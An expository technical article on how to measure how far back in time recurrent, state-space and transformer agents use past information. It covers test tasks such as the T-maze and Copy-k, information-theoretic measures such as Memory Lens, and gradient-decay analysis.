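# Measuring how far back in time recurrent and transformer agents use information

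## How agents carry the past: recurrent state, context windows and test tasks

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. The observation may be a camera image, a hand of cards or the latest message in a conversation, and the action may be a motor command, a move or a word. The agent's observation history is everything it has observed and done so far in the current episode or conversation. Many agents can in principle use all of this history when they act, but they often use much less.

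The lag is the number of steps between a past input and a present output. An agent's memory horizon is the largest lag at which past information still affects its current actions. This horizon depends on how training changed the network, so researchers have to measure it and cannot read it from the agent's specifications.

### Acting on partial information

An agent needs memory when its current observation leaves out information it needs to act well. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* gives the example of two maze junctions that look identical but require different turns. An agent that responds only to its current observation can't tell them apart. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023), a collection of test environments, creates the same need for memory by removing inputs. In the classic CartPole task, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. POPGym's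 "stateless" version removes the positions of the cart and pole but keeps their velocities, so the agent has to work out the positions by adding up past movements.

The formal name for such a setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the version that Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, use, the agent receives an observation o_t at step t and picks an action u_t. Its history at that point is

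H_t = (o_1, u_1, o_2, u_2, …, u_(t-1), o_t)

and its policy π(u_t | H_t) is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in light of that history. The environment then returns a reward and the next observation. If the task is fully observable, o_t already contains everything relevant and the agent loses nothing by ignoring the rest of H_t.

A task can involve a long delay without requiring much memory. In a companion article, Mila's *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Alice needs a month of memory to open a safe with a passcode she set a month ago. Bob needs almost none because he opens his safe with a key that he picked up a month ago and has had in view ever since.

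### Three ways to carry the past

H_t grows with every step, so an agent needs some way of storing it. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case as an encoder that takes the newest record and whatever the agent has retained. The encoder produces a representation for choosing the current action and an updated store for the next step. The main architectures differ in what they use as the store.

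**Recurrent networks** keep a vector of fixed size, the hidden state, and rewrite it at every step:

h_t = f(h_(t-1), o_t, u_(t-1))

The agent applies the same function f at every step. In the oldest design, the Elman network of 1990, f adds a weighted copy of the previous state to the weighted input and passes the sum through a squashing function. From step t on, the agent can use only the information about earlier steps that h_(t-1) stores, because it no longer has the observations themselves.

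Repeated squashing and mixing tend to erase old information and weaken the error signal that training sends back through time. The standard remedy is to add gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), memory cells carry their contents forward unchanged by default. Each cell has an input gate that controls writing, an output gate that controls reading, and a forget gate that controls resetting. A cell holds its value while its forget gate is at 1 and its input gate is at 0. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a related but simpler design with a single state vector.

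**Linear state-space models** also carry a fixed-size state, but they drop the squashing function from the update. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, study the basic form

x_t = A·x_(t-1) + C·z_t

where x_t is the state, z_t the input, and A and C are fixed matrices. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

x_t = C·z_t + A·C·z_(t-1) + A²·C·z_(t-2) + …

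In a linear recurrent network, the input from j steps ago enters the present state multiplied by A^j·C, so the powers of A show how an input's influence changes over time. The sum of these contributions converges when every eigenvalue of A has an absolute value below 1. Nonlinear networks have no such formula.

In recent state-space models, of which Mamba is the best-known family, the input changes how the state is updated. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) describes each coordinate of the state in Mamba-1 as decaying at its own rate, which the current token adjusts. Mamba-2 uses one shared decay factor per head (one of several parallel units in a layer), and Mamba-3 adds a rotation, so the state can change direction as well as shrink. How far back such a model can use information therefore depends on the input, and the same trained weights may retain information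 from one text for a long time but lose it within a few tokens in another.

**Transformers** do not have to compress. For each past step, or each token of text, every layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, and stores them in a cache. To act at step t, the layer computes a query vector q_t, compares it with each stored key k_s, and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

w_(t,s) = exp(q_t·k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q_t·k_r / √d)

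Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The output is the average of the stored values, weighted by those weights. The formula doesn't reduce an entry's weight because it is old, so the network can reach a step 1,000 back as easily as the last one, provided the step's key matches the query and training has taught the network to handle that distance.

Storing every past step takes memory. Wang and colleagues report that the cache of their small three-layer transformer grows by 6 KB per step, to 24.58 MB after 4,000 steps, while their GRU holds 3.1 KB throughout. Designers therefore often cap the context length, the number of past steps or tokens that the architecture lets the agent read, for example with a sliding window that keeps only the most recent entries. Wang and colleagues' own design is a hybrid that reads the current block of up to 32 steps exactly and carries everything older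 in a four-vector summary, which it rewrites whenever the block fills.

### Limits on memory are not measurements of it

State size limits how much an agent can remember. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, so it can encode at most 2^b distinguishable pasts. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to prove that any model with a fixed-size state fails to copy text once the string is long enough, while a two-layer transformer can copy exponentially long strings.

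But that ceiling limits the amount of information, not its age. In one of Bakker's tasks, an LSTM with six memory cells had to balance a pole in one of two modes, with left and right swapped between them. An input indicated the mode only for the first 50 steps, so the LSTM had to retain that one bit from then on. In two runs out of ten, the trained agent balanced the pole indefinitely in both modes, and in the other eight it lasted hundreds or thousands of steps.

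An agent can also fail to retain information that its state has plenty of room for. Ni and colleagues trained LSTM agents with 128-number hidden states on a task that again requires remembering a single bit. The agents began to fail when they had to remember the bit for 250 steps, because they had not learned in training to keep it that long.

Context length is no better as a measurement, and researchers disagree on how to count it. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, define it as the number of past steps an agent can process at time t. That makes it 1 for a recurrent network, which takes in one step at a time and gets earlier information through its hidden state. Ni and colleagues instead put recurrent policies in the class with unlimited context. For transformers, information can come from further back than the attention window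 of a single layer. Wang and colleagues test a transformer whose three layers each attend to the last 40 records, but each layer reads outputs that already mix in earlier records, so information could in principle arrive from 117 steps back.

Even a correct count covers only what the agent could read, which may be more than it uses. Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, notes that selective state-space models such as Mamba are known to have a shorter effective reach than their nominal context. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025) give more direct evidence in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*. They trained four recurrent and state-space networks of matched size on ordinary CartPole, where the current observation is nearly sufficient, and used derivatives to estimate how far back each one used information on average. The estimate was about 2 steps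 for the GRU, 10 for the LSTM and 12 for a linear oscillatory state-space model. All of them scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is best, so neither their scores nor the size of their states would have revealed the difference.

Scores mislead on harder tasks as well. Wang and colleagues trained agents on 500-step maze tasks, then ran them for 4,000 steps. In the last 500 steps, the full-history transformer reached 0.8 goals on average and the GRU reached 19.1, even though the transformer's cache still held every record and was roughly eight thousand times larger than the GRU's state. Clearing the transformer's memory at every new attempt did not stop its decline, so the buildup of old records cannot be the whole explanation. Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023) found a similar reversal in *Memory Gym*. Their GRU agent mostly trailed a transformer agent on the finite tasks but beat it by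 wide margins on every endless version. Comparisons like these mix together what an agent can store, what it learned to store, and how well it copes with unfamiliar conditions.

### Two tasks with a known answer

Anyone proposing a way to measure memory needs cases where the right answer is known beforehand. Two have become standard.

In the T-maze, a cue at the start determines the correct turn at the end. In Bakker's 2001 version, the agent first sees a "road sign", coded 011 or 110. The corridor then looks the same at every step (101), and at the junction (010) the agent must go north or south. The right choice earns 4 points and the wrong one loses 0.1. If the agent walks straight to the junction, it must remember one bit for exactly N steps, where N is the length of the corridor. Bakker's LSTM agents succeeded in every run up to N = 50, and their performance declined gradually as N approached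 70.

Ni and colleagues made the corridor much longer, and transformer agents solved it at 1,500 steps. They also used two versions of the T-maze to separate memory from credit assignment, which means working out that an early action caused a late reward. In the passive version, the agent starts on the cue. In the active version, the cue is one step to the left, and the agent must learn to fetch it even though the detour is rewarded only at the very end. Both versions require long memory, but only the passive one tests it in isolation. The active one also requires credit assignment, and the transformers failed it at 250 steps.

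The task also has a built-in control, because an agent without the cue can do no better than chance. When Wang and colleagues trained their hybrid agent with its summary reset at every block, it chose correctly 51% of the time in a 128-cell corridor. With the summary intact, it chose correctly every time, as did the GRU and the full-history transformer.

The other task is Copy-k, which Morad and colleagues call Repeat Previous. At each step the agent receives a random symbol and must output the one from k steps ago:

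y_t = z_(t-k)

The correct lag is k at every step. A window that reaches back k steps must hold k + 1 observations, because it includes the present one. The policy memory length, which is the shortest recent window of observations and actions that determines the agent's action distribution, is therefore k + 1.

The T-maze and Copy-k tasks place different demands on memory. A T-maze agent has to store only one bit, however long the corridor is. A Copy-10 agent with four possible symbols must keep ten of them in order, which takes 20 bits, and update the whole list at every step. In Copy-k every output depends on the past in the same way, but in the T-maze the cue matters for only one decision, because the best action everywhere in the corridor is to keep walking. A measurement averaged over a whole T-maze episode could therefore miss the one moment when the agent uses information from 1,500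 steps earlier.

The known lag in a test task is the minimum distance back that a trained agent must use information to solve it. An agent that reliably solves Copy-5 must be using information from five steps back. It may also be reacting to inputs from twelve steps back, which the task doesn't require, and its score would not show this.

### One linear unit

The simplest system with a memory is a single number that updates itself:

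x_t = a·x_(t-1) + z_t

At each step the unit multiplies its old value by a and adds the new input. This is the state-space equation with the matrix A reduced to one number and C set to 1. *Simplifying and Understanding State Space Models with Diagonal Linear RNNs* (2022) points out that the coordinates of a diagonal linear network do not interact, so each one follows this same rule with its own multiplier (a complex number, in that design). A large diagonal linear network therefore contains many such units side by side.

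The number a controls how much of the past survives each step. If a is 0, the unit keeps nothing and x_t is just the current input. If a is 0.5, every old input loses half its weight per step. Unrolled, the rule reads

x_t = z_t + a·z_(t-1) + a²·z_(t-2) + a³·z_(t-3) + …

so an input from j steps ago carries weight a^j. With a = 0.9, an input keeps about 35% of its weight after 10 steps and almost nothing after 100. With a = 0.99 it still has about 37% after 100. At a = 1 the unit becomes a running total in which no input ever fades, and above 1 old inputs grow until they swamp everything recent. A negative a flips the sign of each contribution at every step, with the fading governed by its size as before.

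Even this system's reach into the past is debatable. When a is strictly between 0 and 1, the weight a^j never reaches zero, so in the strictest sense every past input still counts. But with a = 0.9, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.00003, which will rarely change a decision. When a = 1, the weights don't fade, but the unit stores only the sum of its inputs, so an observer who sees x_t = 7 cannot tell which inputs produced it or in what order. Nonlinear networks can also hold a memory in ways the linear unit can't, such as by settling into one of several stable states.

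For a linear unit, we can work out from the equation how far back it uses information. This is harder for a trained agent, which may have millions or billions of weights, gates that open and close depending on the input, and a cache full of records that it may or may not read.

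## What it means to use past information

To say that an agent uses an observation from twenty steps ago may mean only that its network could still read that observation, or it may mean that the agent would do worse without it. People run at least five claims together under the same phrase:

1. The past is accessible. The architecture has some path from the old input to the present output.
2. The past is stored. Someone who saw only the agent's internal state could tell something about the old input.
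3. The output is sensitive to it. Changing the old input, with all later inputs held fixed, changes the numbers that the network puts out.
4. Behaviour depends on it. The change alters which action the agent takes, or how often it takes it.
5. Performance benefits from it. The agent does better with the information than without it.

As long as the information travels inside the agent, a later claim implies the earlier ones. The reverse fails at every step.

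### Where each claim holds without the next

**Accessible but not stored.** A running total takes in every input and keeps no trace of their order. Trained networks lose information less predictably. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained simulated robots to imitate demonstrations of typing a seven-digit password, with the buttons in new positions each time. To choose the next button, a policy must know how many it has already pressed, and its input window covered the frames it needed for that. On the demonstrations, a classifier could read the count from the policy's internal features. On the policy's own attempts, which drifted away from the demonstrations, the classifier's error rose 7.2-fold for policies trained to predict 10 actions at a time and 2.9-fold for those trained to predict 50. The frames were in the window all along. (The count may have survived in a form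 that the classifier had not learned to read, so its failure is not proof of absence.)

A model can store information without using it to produce its output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), simple classifiers could read the nesting depth, a distance within the nesting structure, and the identity of the last open bracket from the internal state of a transformer trained on strings of brackets. Deleting the parts of the state that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on task performance, but blocking the network's attention to the last open bracket ruined performance.

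Language models show something similar over longer stretches of text. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) called it "know but don't tell". The models' internal states encoded where in a long text the needed information was, but their answers were often wrong. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) ran a sharper test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Each prompt gave a value to one key and then a competing value to a second key, with filler after each, and asked for the first key's value. At a filler length of 256 tokens, a linear classifier on Qwen2.5-3B's final-layer state recovered the right value in 74% of the trials where the model picked a wrong one, compared with 2% by chance.

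Karim and colleagues express the gap in terms of mutual information, which the rest of this section needs too. The entropy of a variable Y measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y)·log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty about one that disappears on learning the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

If V is the correct value, S the model's internal state and Y its answer, then I(V; S) is the available information and I(V; Y) is the used information. The model computes Y from S, so the used information can't exceed the available information. A wrong answer doesn't prove that V had no effect on the output, because the correct value's score may have risen without becoming the highest.

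An agent's output can also understate its memory when nothing has visibly gone wrong. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) fed language models long strings of letters generated by random processes with hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks its belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far. Linear classifiers recovered the belief states from the models' activations well (R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer). Yet Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The high R² alone isn't evidence of long memory, because recent letters may determine most of a belief state. Stronger evidence that the output understates what the model retains is that, for most models and processes, a readout trained on the intermediate layers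 predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did.

**Sensitive, but with no effect on behaviour.** Take inputs z that are always +1 or −1, and an agent that moves right when the score

s_t = 3·z_t + ½·z_(t-1) + ¼·z_(t-2) + ⅛·z_(t-3) + …

is positive, and left otherwise. The derivative of the score with respect to the previous input is always ½. But all the past terms together never exceed 1 in size, so they can't flip the sign that 3·z_t sets, and the action depends on the present input alone. The gap closes if the agent chooses at random with probabilities that follow the score, because then every past input shifts those probabilities a little.

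An agent's behaviour can depend on past information that makes its performance worse. *MOON* (2026) tested four navigation policies that use a camera to follow written directions through a simulated building. It ran each policy twice from the same moment in the simulator, once with its visual history and once with that history cleared. Clearing the history while the agent was on the route cut the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%, but clearing it just after the agent had strayed more than two metres raised the rate from 13.7% to 28.6%. Strayed agents that kept their history tended to keep walking straight. Right after a forward step, they continued without turning in 48% of cases, compared with 2% for a shortest-path planner in the same spots.

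Most of the effect of history on those strayed agents did not depend on its content. Ten or more steps after the deviation, their success rate was 13.2 percentage points lower with a full history than with a cleared one, and it was still 12.5 points lower when the full history was replaced with one from a different scene. So evidence that behaviour depends on having a history is not enough to show that it depends on the information in that history.

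### What a task requires

The requirements of a task are easier to define than an agent's use of the past, and Ni and colleagues do so with four lengths. Each is the smallest number n of recent observations, together with the actions between them, that can stand in for the whole history H_t without changing a particular quantity:

- the reward memory length m_reward preserves the expected reward for taking action u_t now;
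- the transition memory length m_transit preserves the probabilities of the next observation, given u_t;
- the policy memory length l_mem(π) preserves the action probabilities of policy π;
- the value memory length l_value(π) preserves the value of each action, which is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes it and then follows π.

The reward and transition lengths belong to the task, and the policy and value lengths to a policy in it. As in Copy-k, a length of n corresponds to a greatest lag of n − 1. For an optimal policy π* with the shortest policy memory length among all optimal ones, Ni and colleagues prove that

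l_mem(π*) ≤ l_value(π*) ≤ max(m_reward, m_transit)

The proof of the upper bound writes the value out as a sum of future rewards. Those rewards depend on the task's reward rule, its transitions and the policy's later choices. The policy next chooses one step from now, so its window reaches back over at most l_mem(π) − 1 of the observations available today. For any policy, then,

l_value(π) ≤ max(m_reward, m_transit, l_mem(π) − 1)

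For the left-hand inequality, suppose π* needed a longer window to act than to compute its values. An agent could then compute the values from the shorter window and always take the best action. It would do at least as well as π* with less memory, which contradicts the choice of π*. So l_mem(π*) ≤ l_value(π*), and the last term in the maximum therefore never sets the bound.

The bound is useful because the reward and transition lengths can be worked out from a task's rules, but it may be very loose. For one MiniGrid maze, Ni and colleagues put the policy memory length at no more than 51 steps and the bound at 1,445. In the Repeat First task, the bound is the full length of the episode, but the policy memory length is 2 because the agent can copy its own previous answer.

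Another of their examples shows that an agent may need memory to estimate value but not to choose the best action. Suppose each step earns points that depend only on the current observation and action, but the environment pays out the sum at the end. The final reward depends on every step, so m_reward is the whole episode. But points already earned add the same constant to the value of every action and can't change which one is best, so the optimal policy needs no memory. Many agents train a value estimator alongside the policy, and in some, including actor-critic agents that Ni and colleagues built, both read from one shared sequence model. A researcher who finds old information in that model's state may have found something that only the value estimator needs.

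None of these lengths measures how far back a trained agent actually uses information. An agent with no memory can still guess which way to turn at the T-maze's junction, so an agent trained on a task that requires 1,500 steps of memory may use none. An agent can also rely too much on the past. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) measured how strongly robot policies' actions depended on their own previous actions, relative to the same dependence in the demonstrators' actions. A ratio above 1 indicates that a policy copies its recent actions too closely, a common fault in imitation learning. Modern diffusion policies had ratios well below 1, although they received long histories as input.

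Sometimes the task doesn't determine which past moment an agent must use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, describe a system with two states in which action b leads from state 0 to state 1, and the system never leaves state 1. Suppose the agent took b at step 0 and has been in state 1 since. Knowing what happened at any one of steps 0, 1 or 2 is enough to predict that it will still be there at step 3, so two agents could make the same correct prediction from different moments.

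### Context length, correlation horizon and test design

For designing a test, Cherepanov and colleagues compare an agent's context length K with a property of the task that they call the correlation horizon. If an event begins at step t_e and lasts for a further Δt steps, and the agent needs it for a decision at step t_r, the correlation horizon is

ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

For an event that lasts one step, Δt is 0 and ξ is the lag plus one. The T-maze with a corridor of length L has a single value, ξ = L + 1, while other tasks contain many event–decision pairs with different values.

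When K is at least as large as the largest ξ, everything the agent needs is in its window, so the test measures only whether it can find information there. Cherepanov and colleagues call this ability short-term memory. When K is smaller than the smallest ξ, the agent can succeed only by carrying information forward from outside the window, which they call long-term memory. For values of K in between, the score reflects both.

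Mixing different values of ξ in one test can give misleading results, as an experiment with a transformer agent in a MiniGrid memory task shows. When the corridors varied in length, giving ξ between 7 and 22, the agent had high success with a context of either 22 or 14 steps. When every corridor was set to ξ = 22, the agent with the 14-step context failed. Many of the varied corridors were short enough for the cue to remain within that context, so the average success rate hid the failures in longer corridors.

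The choice of test lengths can reverse the ranking of two agents. In their T-maze experiments with imitation learners, a transformer succeeded only on corridors no longer than those it had trained on, while an LSTM also succeeded on longer ones. At a training length of 300, however, the transformer scored 100% and the LSTM 87%, and at 600 and 900 the LSTM collapsed. Anyone testing only at the training length would conclude that the transformer had the better memory. A sound test therefore fixes ξ at a value above K, then repeats the measurement with ξ beyond the lengths seen in training.

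### Memory Lens

A score on such a test shows only that an agent used at least the information the task demanded. In *Memory Lens*, Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) proposed measuring an agent's use of past information directly, by recording its behaviour and estimating how much its past helps predict its next action. The method doesn't require access to the network or control over the environment, so in principle it also works on animals and people.

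Write e_t = (o_t, u_t, r_t) for everything recorded at step t: observation, action and reward. Memory Lens starts with the information that the current observation carries about the current action, and then adds the past one step at a time, most recent first:

M_0 = I(u_t; o_t)

M_1 = I(u_t; e_(t-1) | o_t)

M_2 = I(u_t; e_(t-2) | o_t, e_(t-1))

M_i = I(u_t; e_(t-i) | o_t, e_(t-1), …, e_(t-i+1))

The bar means "given", so M_i is the information about the action that you gain by looking i steps back when you already know everything more recent. In Copy-3 with four equally likely symbols, a perfect agent has M_3 = 2 bits, and every other M_i is zero. If every M_i from M_1 onward is zero, the agent acts on the current observation alone.

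The terms from M_1 onward add up to I(u_t; entire past | o_t), the total information that the past carries about the action beyond what the current observation provides. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), a paper on memory for robot policies, applies this quantity to an expert's actions to define how much a memory should hold. The memory is sufficient when the rest of the history adds no further information about those actions.

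**The estimator.** Each M_i is a combination of four entropies. With C for the more recent records that the definition takes as given,

M_i = H(u_t, C) + H(e_(t-i), C) − H(u_t, e_(t-i), C) − H(C)

An entropy can be estimated by counting. If N samples contain k different values, and value j turned up n_j times, the plain estimate in natural units (nats, of about 1.44 bits each) is

Ĥ = ln N − (1/N)·Σ n_j·ln n_j

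The plain entropy estimate comes out too low when many values are rare. Dann and colleagues used a correction by Peter Grassberger, which replaces ln n_j with a function G(n_j) that is nearly the same for large counts but lower for small ones. A value seen once contributes ln 1 = 0 to the plain sum and about −1.27 to the corrected one. The sum is subtracted in the entropy formula, so the correction raises the estimate. They got very similar results with other estimators.

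**The permutation test.** Even a corrected estimate can show memory where there is none. If every long history in the data occurs only once, each one "predicts" its action perfectly, even if the actions are random. So Dann and colleagues replaced each action with a random draw from the agent's overall action frequencies, recomputed the estimate, and repeated this 100 times. They counted M_i as significant if it reached the 95th percentile of these values.

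The random draws depend on neither the current screen nor the past, so the comparison is with an agent that responds to nothing. A closer comparison for M_i would shuffle actions only among moments that share the same recent records. Using fully random actions is probably more likely to miss real memory than to detect memory that isn't there, because they allow more chance patterns than actions largely determined by the current screen.

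Dann and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, a standard type of game-playing agent, on 49 Atari games for 50 million steps each. These networks see only the last four frames, so M_1, M_2 and M_3 can be positive, but everything from M_4 on must be zero. Estimates from 10,000 recorded games per agent showed that use of the three older frames differed sharply from one Atari game to another, although the architecture and training settings were the same.

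Pooling all time steps dilutes rare uses of past information, such as the single turn in a T-maze. With a corridor of 50 steps, the cue's one bit averages about 0.02 bits per decision over the 51 decisions.

**The bound on memory.** Suppose an agent's memory can be in one of K states (K here is not the context length), and that at each step the old memory state and the new record determine the next memory state. Let C(π) be the smallest K with which any agent could reproduce policy π exactly. Dann and colleagues prove that, for every step t,

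M_1 + M_2 + … + M_(t-1) ≤ log C(π)

Once the current observation is known, the past can influence the action only through the memory state. The past therefore provides no more information about the action than that state does, which is at most log K if the state has K possible values. The theorem also holds if the analyst looks only at moments selected by the history and current observation. In the T-maze, restricting the data to arrivals at the junction raises the information from 0.02 bits to 1 bit, which is exactly the memory the task requires.

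The bound concerns one action at a time, so it cannot exceed the information in one action. Atari has at most 18 actions, so the bound there is at most about 4.2 bits. A perfect Copy-10 agent with four symbols must hold 20 bits, but its total is only 2 bits. A low total is therefore a poor guide to how large the memory has to be.

### Two examples where the lags mislead

Let each observation be a fresh random bit b_t, and let the agent output the exclusive-or (XOR) of the last two past bits:

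u_t = b_(t-1) ⊕ b_(t-2)

The output is 1 if b_(t-1) and b_(t-2) differ and 0 if they match. Given b_(t-1) alone, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so M_1 = 0. Adding b_(t-2) determines the output, so M_2 = 1 bit. Memory Lens therefore attributes all of the information to b_(t-2), even though both inputs are equally necessary. An analyst who lengthened the window one step at a time and stopped at the first zero would conclude that the agent had no memory.

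Now suppose the environment draws one random bit at the start and displays it in every observation, and the agent outputs that bit. The current observation already determines the action, so M_0 = 1 bit and M_i = 0 at every past lag. This holds even if the network ignores the current observation and reads the copy from step 1. Similarly, Mila's Bob has his key in view all month, so we can't tell from his behaviour whether he looks at it or remembers it.

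James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, explain both results in a critique of transfer entropy, a measure of influence between time series that has the same form as M_i. It is tempting to read "given C" as "with the contribution of C subtracted", and that reading is wrong. What two sources X_1 and X_2 tell about an outcome Y divides into a redundant part R that either source supplies, unique parts U_1 and U_2, and a synergistic part S that only the two together supply:

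I(X_1; Y) = R + U_1

I(X_1; Y | X_2) = U_1 + S

Conditioning removes redundant information and adds synergistic information. The XOR example contains only synergistic information, while the repeated bit is entirely redundant. Unique information best matches the idea of "information from this lag", but James and colleagues noted that there was no generally accepted way to compute it.

Dropping the conditioning causes different errors. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) points out that plain mutual information between a past input and a present output lumps together direct dependence and dependence that both share with a third variable. Wang, Li and colleagues take another way out and average over every order in which one could add the past steps, as the Shapley value in game theory does when it divides a team's winnings among its members. That removes the arbitrary choice of order but is expensive,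 since ten past steps have 3,628,800 orders, and they mostly confine it to small artificial tasks. The three approaches give the following, in bits, with the repeated value shown for an episode of two steps:

| Measure | XOR, lag 1 | XOR, lag 2 | Repeated bit, lag 0 | Repeated bit, lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mutual information | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory Lens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all orders | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

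Averaging treats the lags fairly, but it gives the same answer when the agent needs both observations as when either one would do.

Memory Lens still identifies the greatest lag correctly in the XOR case. If M_i is zero for every i beyond some n, the last n records and the current observation contain all the past information that is relevant to the action. This condition matches Ni and colleagues' policy memory length of n + 1, except that the records in Memory Lens include rewards and the condition is judged on the situations that came up in the data. The largest lag with a positive M_i is therefore easier to defend than the sizes of the individual M_i values.

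### What watching an agent cannot settle

The repeated bit shows the main limit of passive observation. As long as the copies agree, agents that read different copies behave identically, and no number of recordings can distinguish them. The theorem about C(π) still holds, since reproducing the behaviour takes no memory, but it describes only the behaviour, and the network producing it may work differently. The agents behave differently only when the copies disagree, which usually requires changing one copy and leaving the others alone. Dann and colleagues suggested manipulating an agent's observations and rewards as a next step.

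Recordings also cover only the histories that occurred. Suppose an agent changes all its actions if a certain code appeared at step 1, which happens in one episode out of a thousand. Knowing whether the code appeared provides only 0.011 bits of information on average, so it can add no more than that to any M_i. If the code never appears in the recordings, it adds nothing.

A positive M_i also needs careful interpretation, because the record e_(t-1) includes the agent's previous action, which may reflect an older observation. For example, if an Atari network chooses each move using only the frame from two steps earlier, its previous move depended on the frame from three steps ago. Successive frames are similar, so that move helps predict the current one, and M_1 can be positive even though the network reads nothing at lag 1.

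### Why rich observations defeat the method

Counting works only if the same histories recur. In Copy-10 with four symbols, a window of eleven observations can take about 4.2 million forms. *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014) shows that, for two variables with S possible values each, plain counting needs on the order of S² samples to estimate their mutual information, while the best possible estimators need on the order of S²/ln S. The number of possible windows grows exponentially with the lag, so each further step back multiplies the data required.

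Atari screens can recur across thousands of games because a simple program generates them, but frames from a robot's camera practically never repeat. If every current observation in the data is unique, the four entropies in M_i are equal and cancel, so M_i is zero at every past lag regardless of what the agent does. M_0 is at its maximum because each frame seems to determine its action. Shuffled actions would give the same M_0, so the permutation test helps prevent a false conclusion from that value, but it can't detect any use of past observations that the estimate missed.

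Better statistics can't fully fix this. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that any method which gives a trustworthy lower bound on mutual information for every possible distribution will, with high probability, give a bound of at most 2·ln N + 5 nats from N samples. Dann and colleagues could have recorded at most a hundred million steps per game, which puts the limit at about 60 bits. An action carries far less information than that, so this limit doesn't rule out measuring M_i. But the paper proves a similar limit for entropies, and Dann and colleagues compute M_i as a small difference between the entropies of whole windows of images, and those entropies can be very large.

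*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* favours estimating entropies by training predictors, although this gives up a guarantee on the estimate. For Memory Lens, this means training one model to predict the action from the last i − 1 records and another to predict it from the last i, then taking the difference in their errors as M_i. This method does not require any history to occur twice, but the result depends on what the predictors learn. If they fail to learn the XOR rule, the measurement will show no memory in an agent that has it.

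Another option is to compress the observations or internal states first. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained networks to turn a language model's internal states into a small set of discrete codes, and measured the mutual information between the code for the model's next-token decision and the codes for earlier 16-token blocks. Older blocks carried information about the decision, as did the most recent ones. This kind of estimate misses whatever the codes discard, and compressing sixteen tokens into one code can easily lose a single old detail that decides an answer.

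## Gradient decay: how sensitive the present output is to past inputs

With access to a network's weights, you can use derivatives to calculate how much the present output in one recorded episode would change if one past observation changed slightly and the rest of the recording stayed the same. Unlike Memory Lens, this method doesn't need any history to occur twice.

The result is a Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each of the c numbers in the output and one column for each of the d numbers in the observation. Each entry is the derivative of one output number with respect to one observation number. The calculation holds all later observations and actions fixed, so it misses any information that the agent passes forward through its own actions.

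### One factor for every step

Write a recurrent network's update as h_t = f(h_(t-1), o_t) and its output as y_t = g(h_t). An observation from j steps ago first changes the hidden state h_(t-j), which changes h_(t-j+1), and so on up to the present. The chain rule multiplies these effects together:

∂y_t/∂o_(t-j) = G_t · J_t · J_(t-1) · … · J_(t-j+1) · B_(t-j)

Here B_(t-j) is the effect of the observation on the hidden state at the step the observation arrives, J_i = ∂h_i/∂h_(i-1) is the effect of one hidden state on the next, and G_t is the effect of the present state on the output. The product contains one J matrix for each of the j steps of lag.

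If no J stretches a vector by more than a factor κ, the sensitivity at lag j is at most a constant times κ^j. With κ = 0.9, at most about 0.5% remains after 50 steps. If the matrices keep stretching the same direction by 1.1, the sensitivity grows 117-fold over 50 steps. Over long lags, the sensitivity avoids both extremes only if the stretch factors average very close to 1.

Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, state the condition for decay in terms of eigenvalues, which must stay below some constant smaller than 1. That is enough when J is the same at every step, but J usually varies. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) have only zero eigenvalues, yet alternating between them multiplies vectors along one direction by 4 every two steps. The stretching factor κ is therefore safer to bound.

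In an Elman network, J is the weight matrix multiplied by the slopes of the squashing function. Hochreiter, in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, uses the fact that the logistic squashing function never has a slope above ¼. In a network of n units with no weight larger than w, an error signal sent back q steps shrinks to at most

n · (n·w/4)^q

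of its original size. For ten units with weights up to 0.2, that is about 0.00001 after 20 steps. Larger weights don't reliably help, because they push units towards the flat ends of the squashing function, where the slope is close to zero. (A network can also keep a memory by settling into one of several stable states, and its gradients can vanish while the memory lasts.) In an LSTM, the main path runs through the memory cell and each step multiplies the gradient by the forget gate, so a gate at 1 passes it on unchanged.

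For the linear unit x_t = a·x_(t-1) + z_t, every J is simply a, so the derivative with respect to the input at lag j is a^j. When a lies between 0 and 1, those weights give a mean lag of

Σ j·a^j / Σ a^j = [a/(1−a)²] / [1/(1−a)] = a/(1−a)

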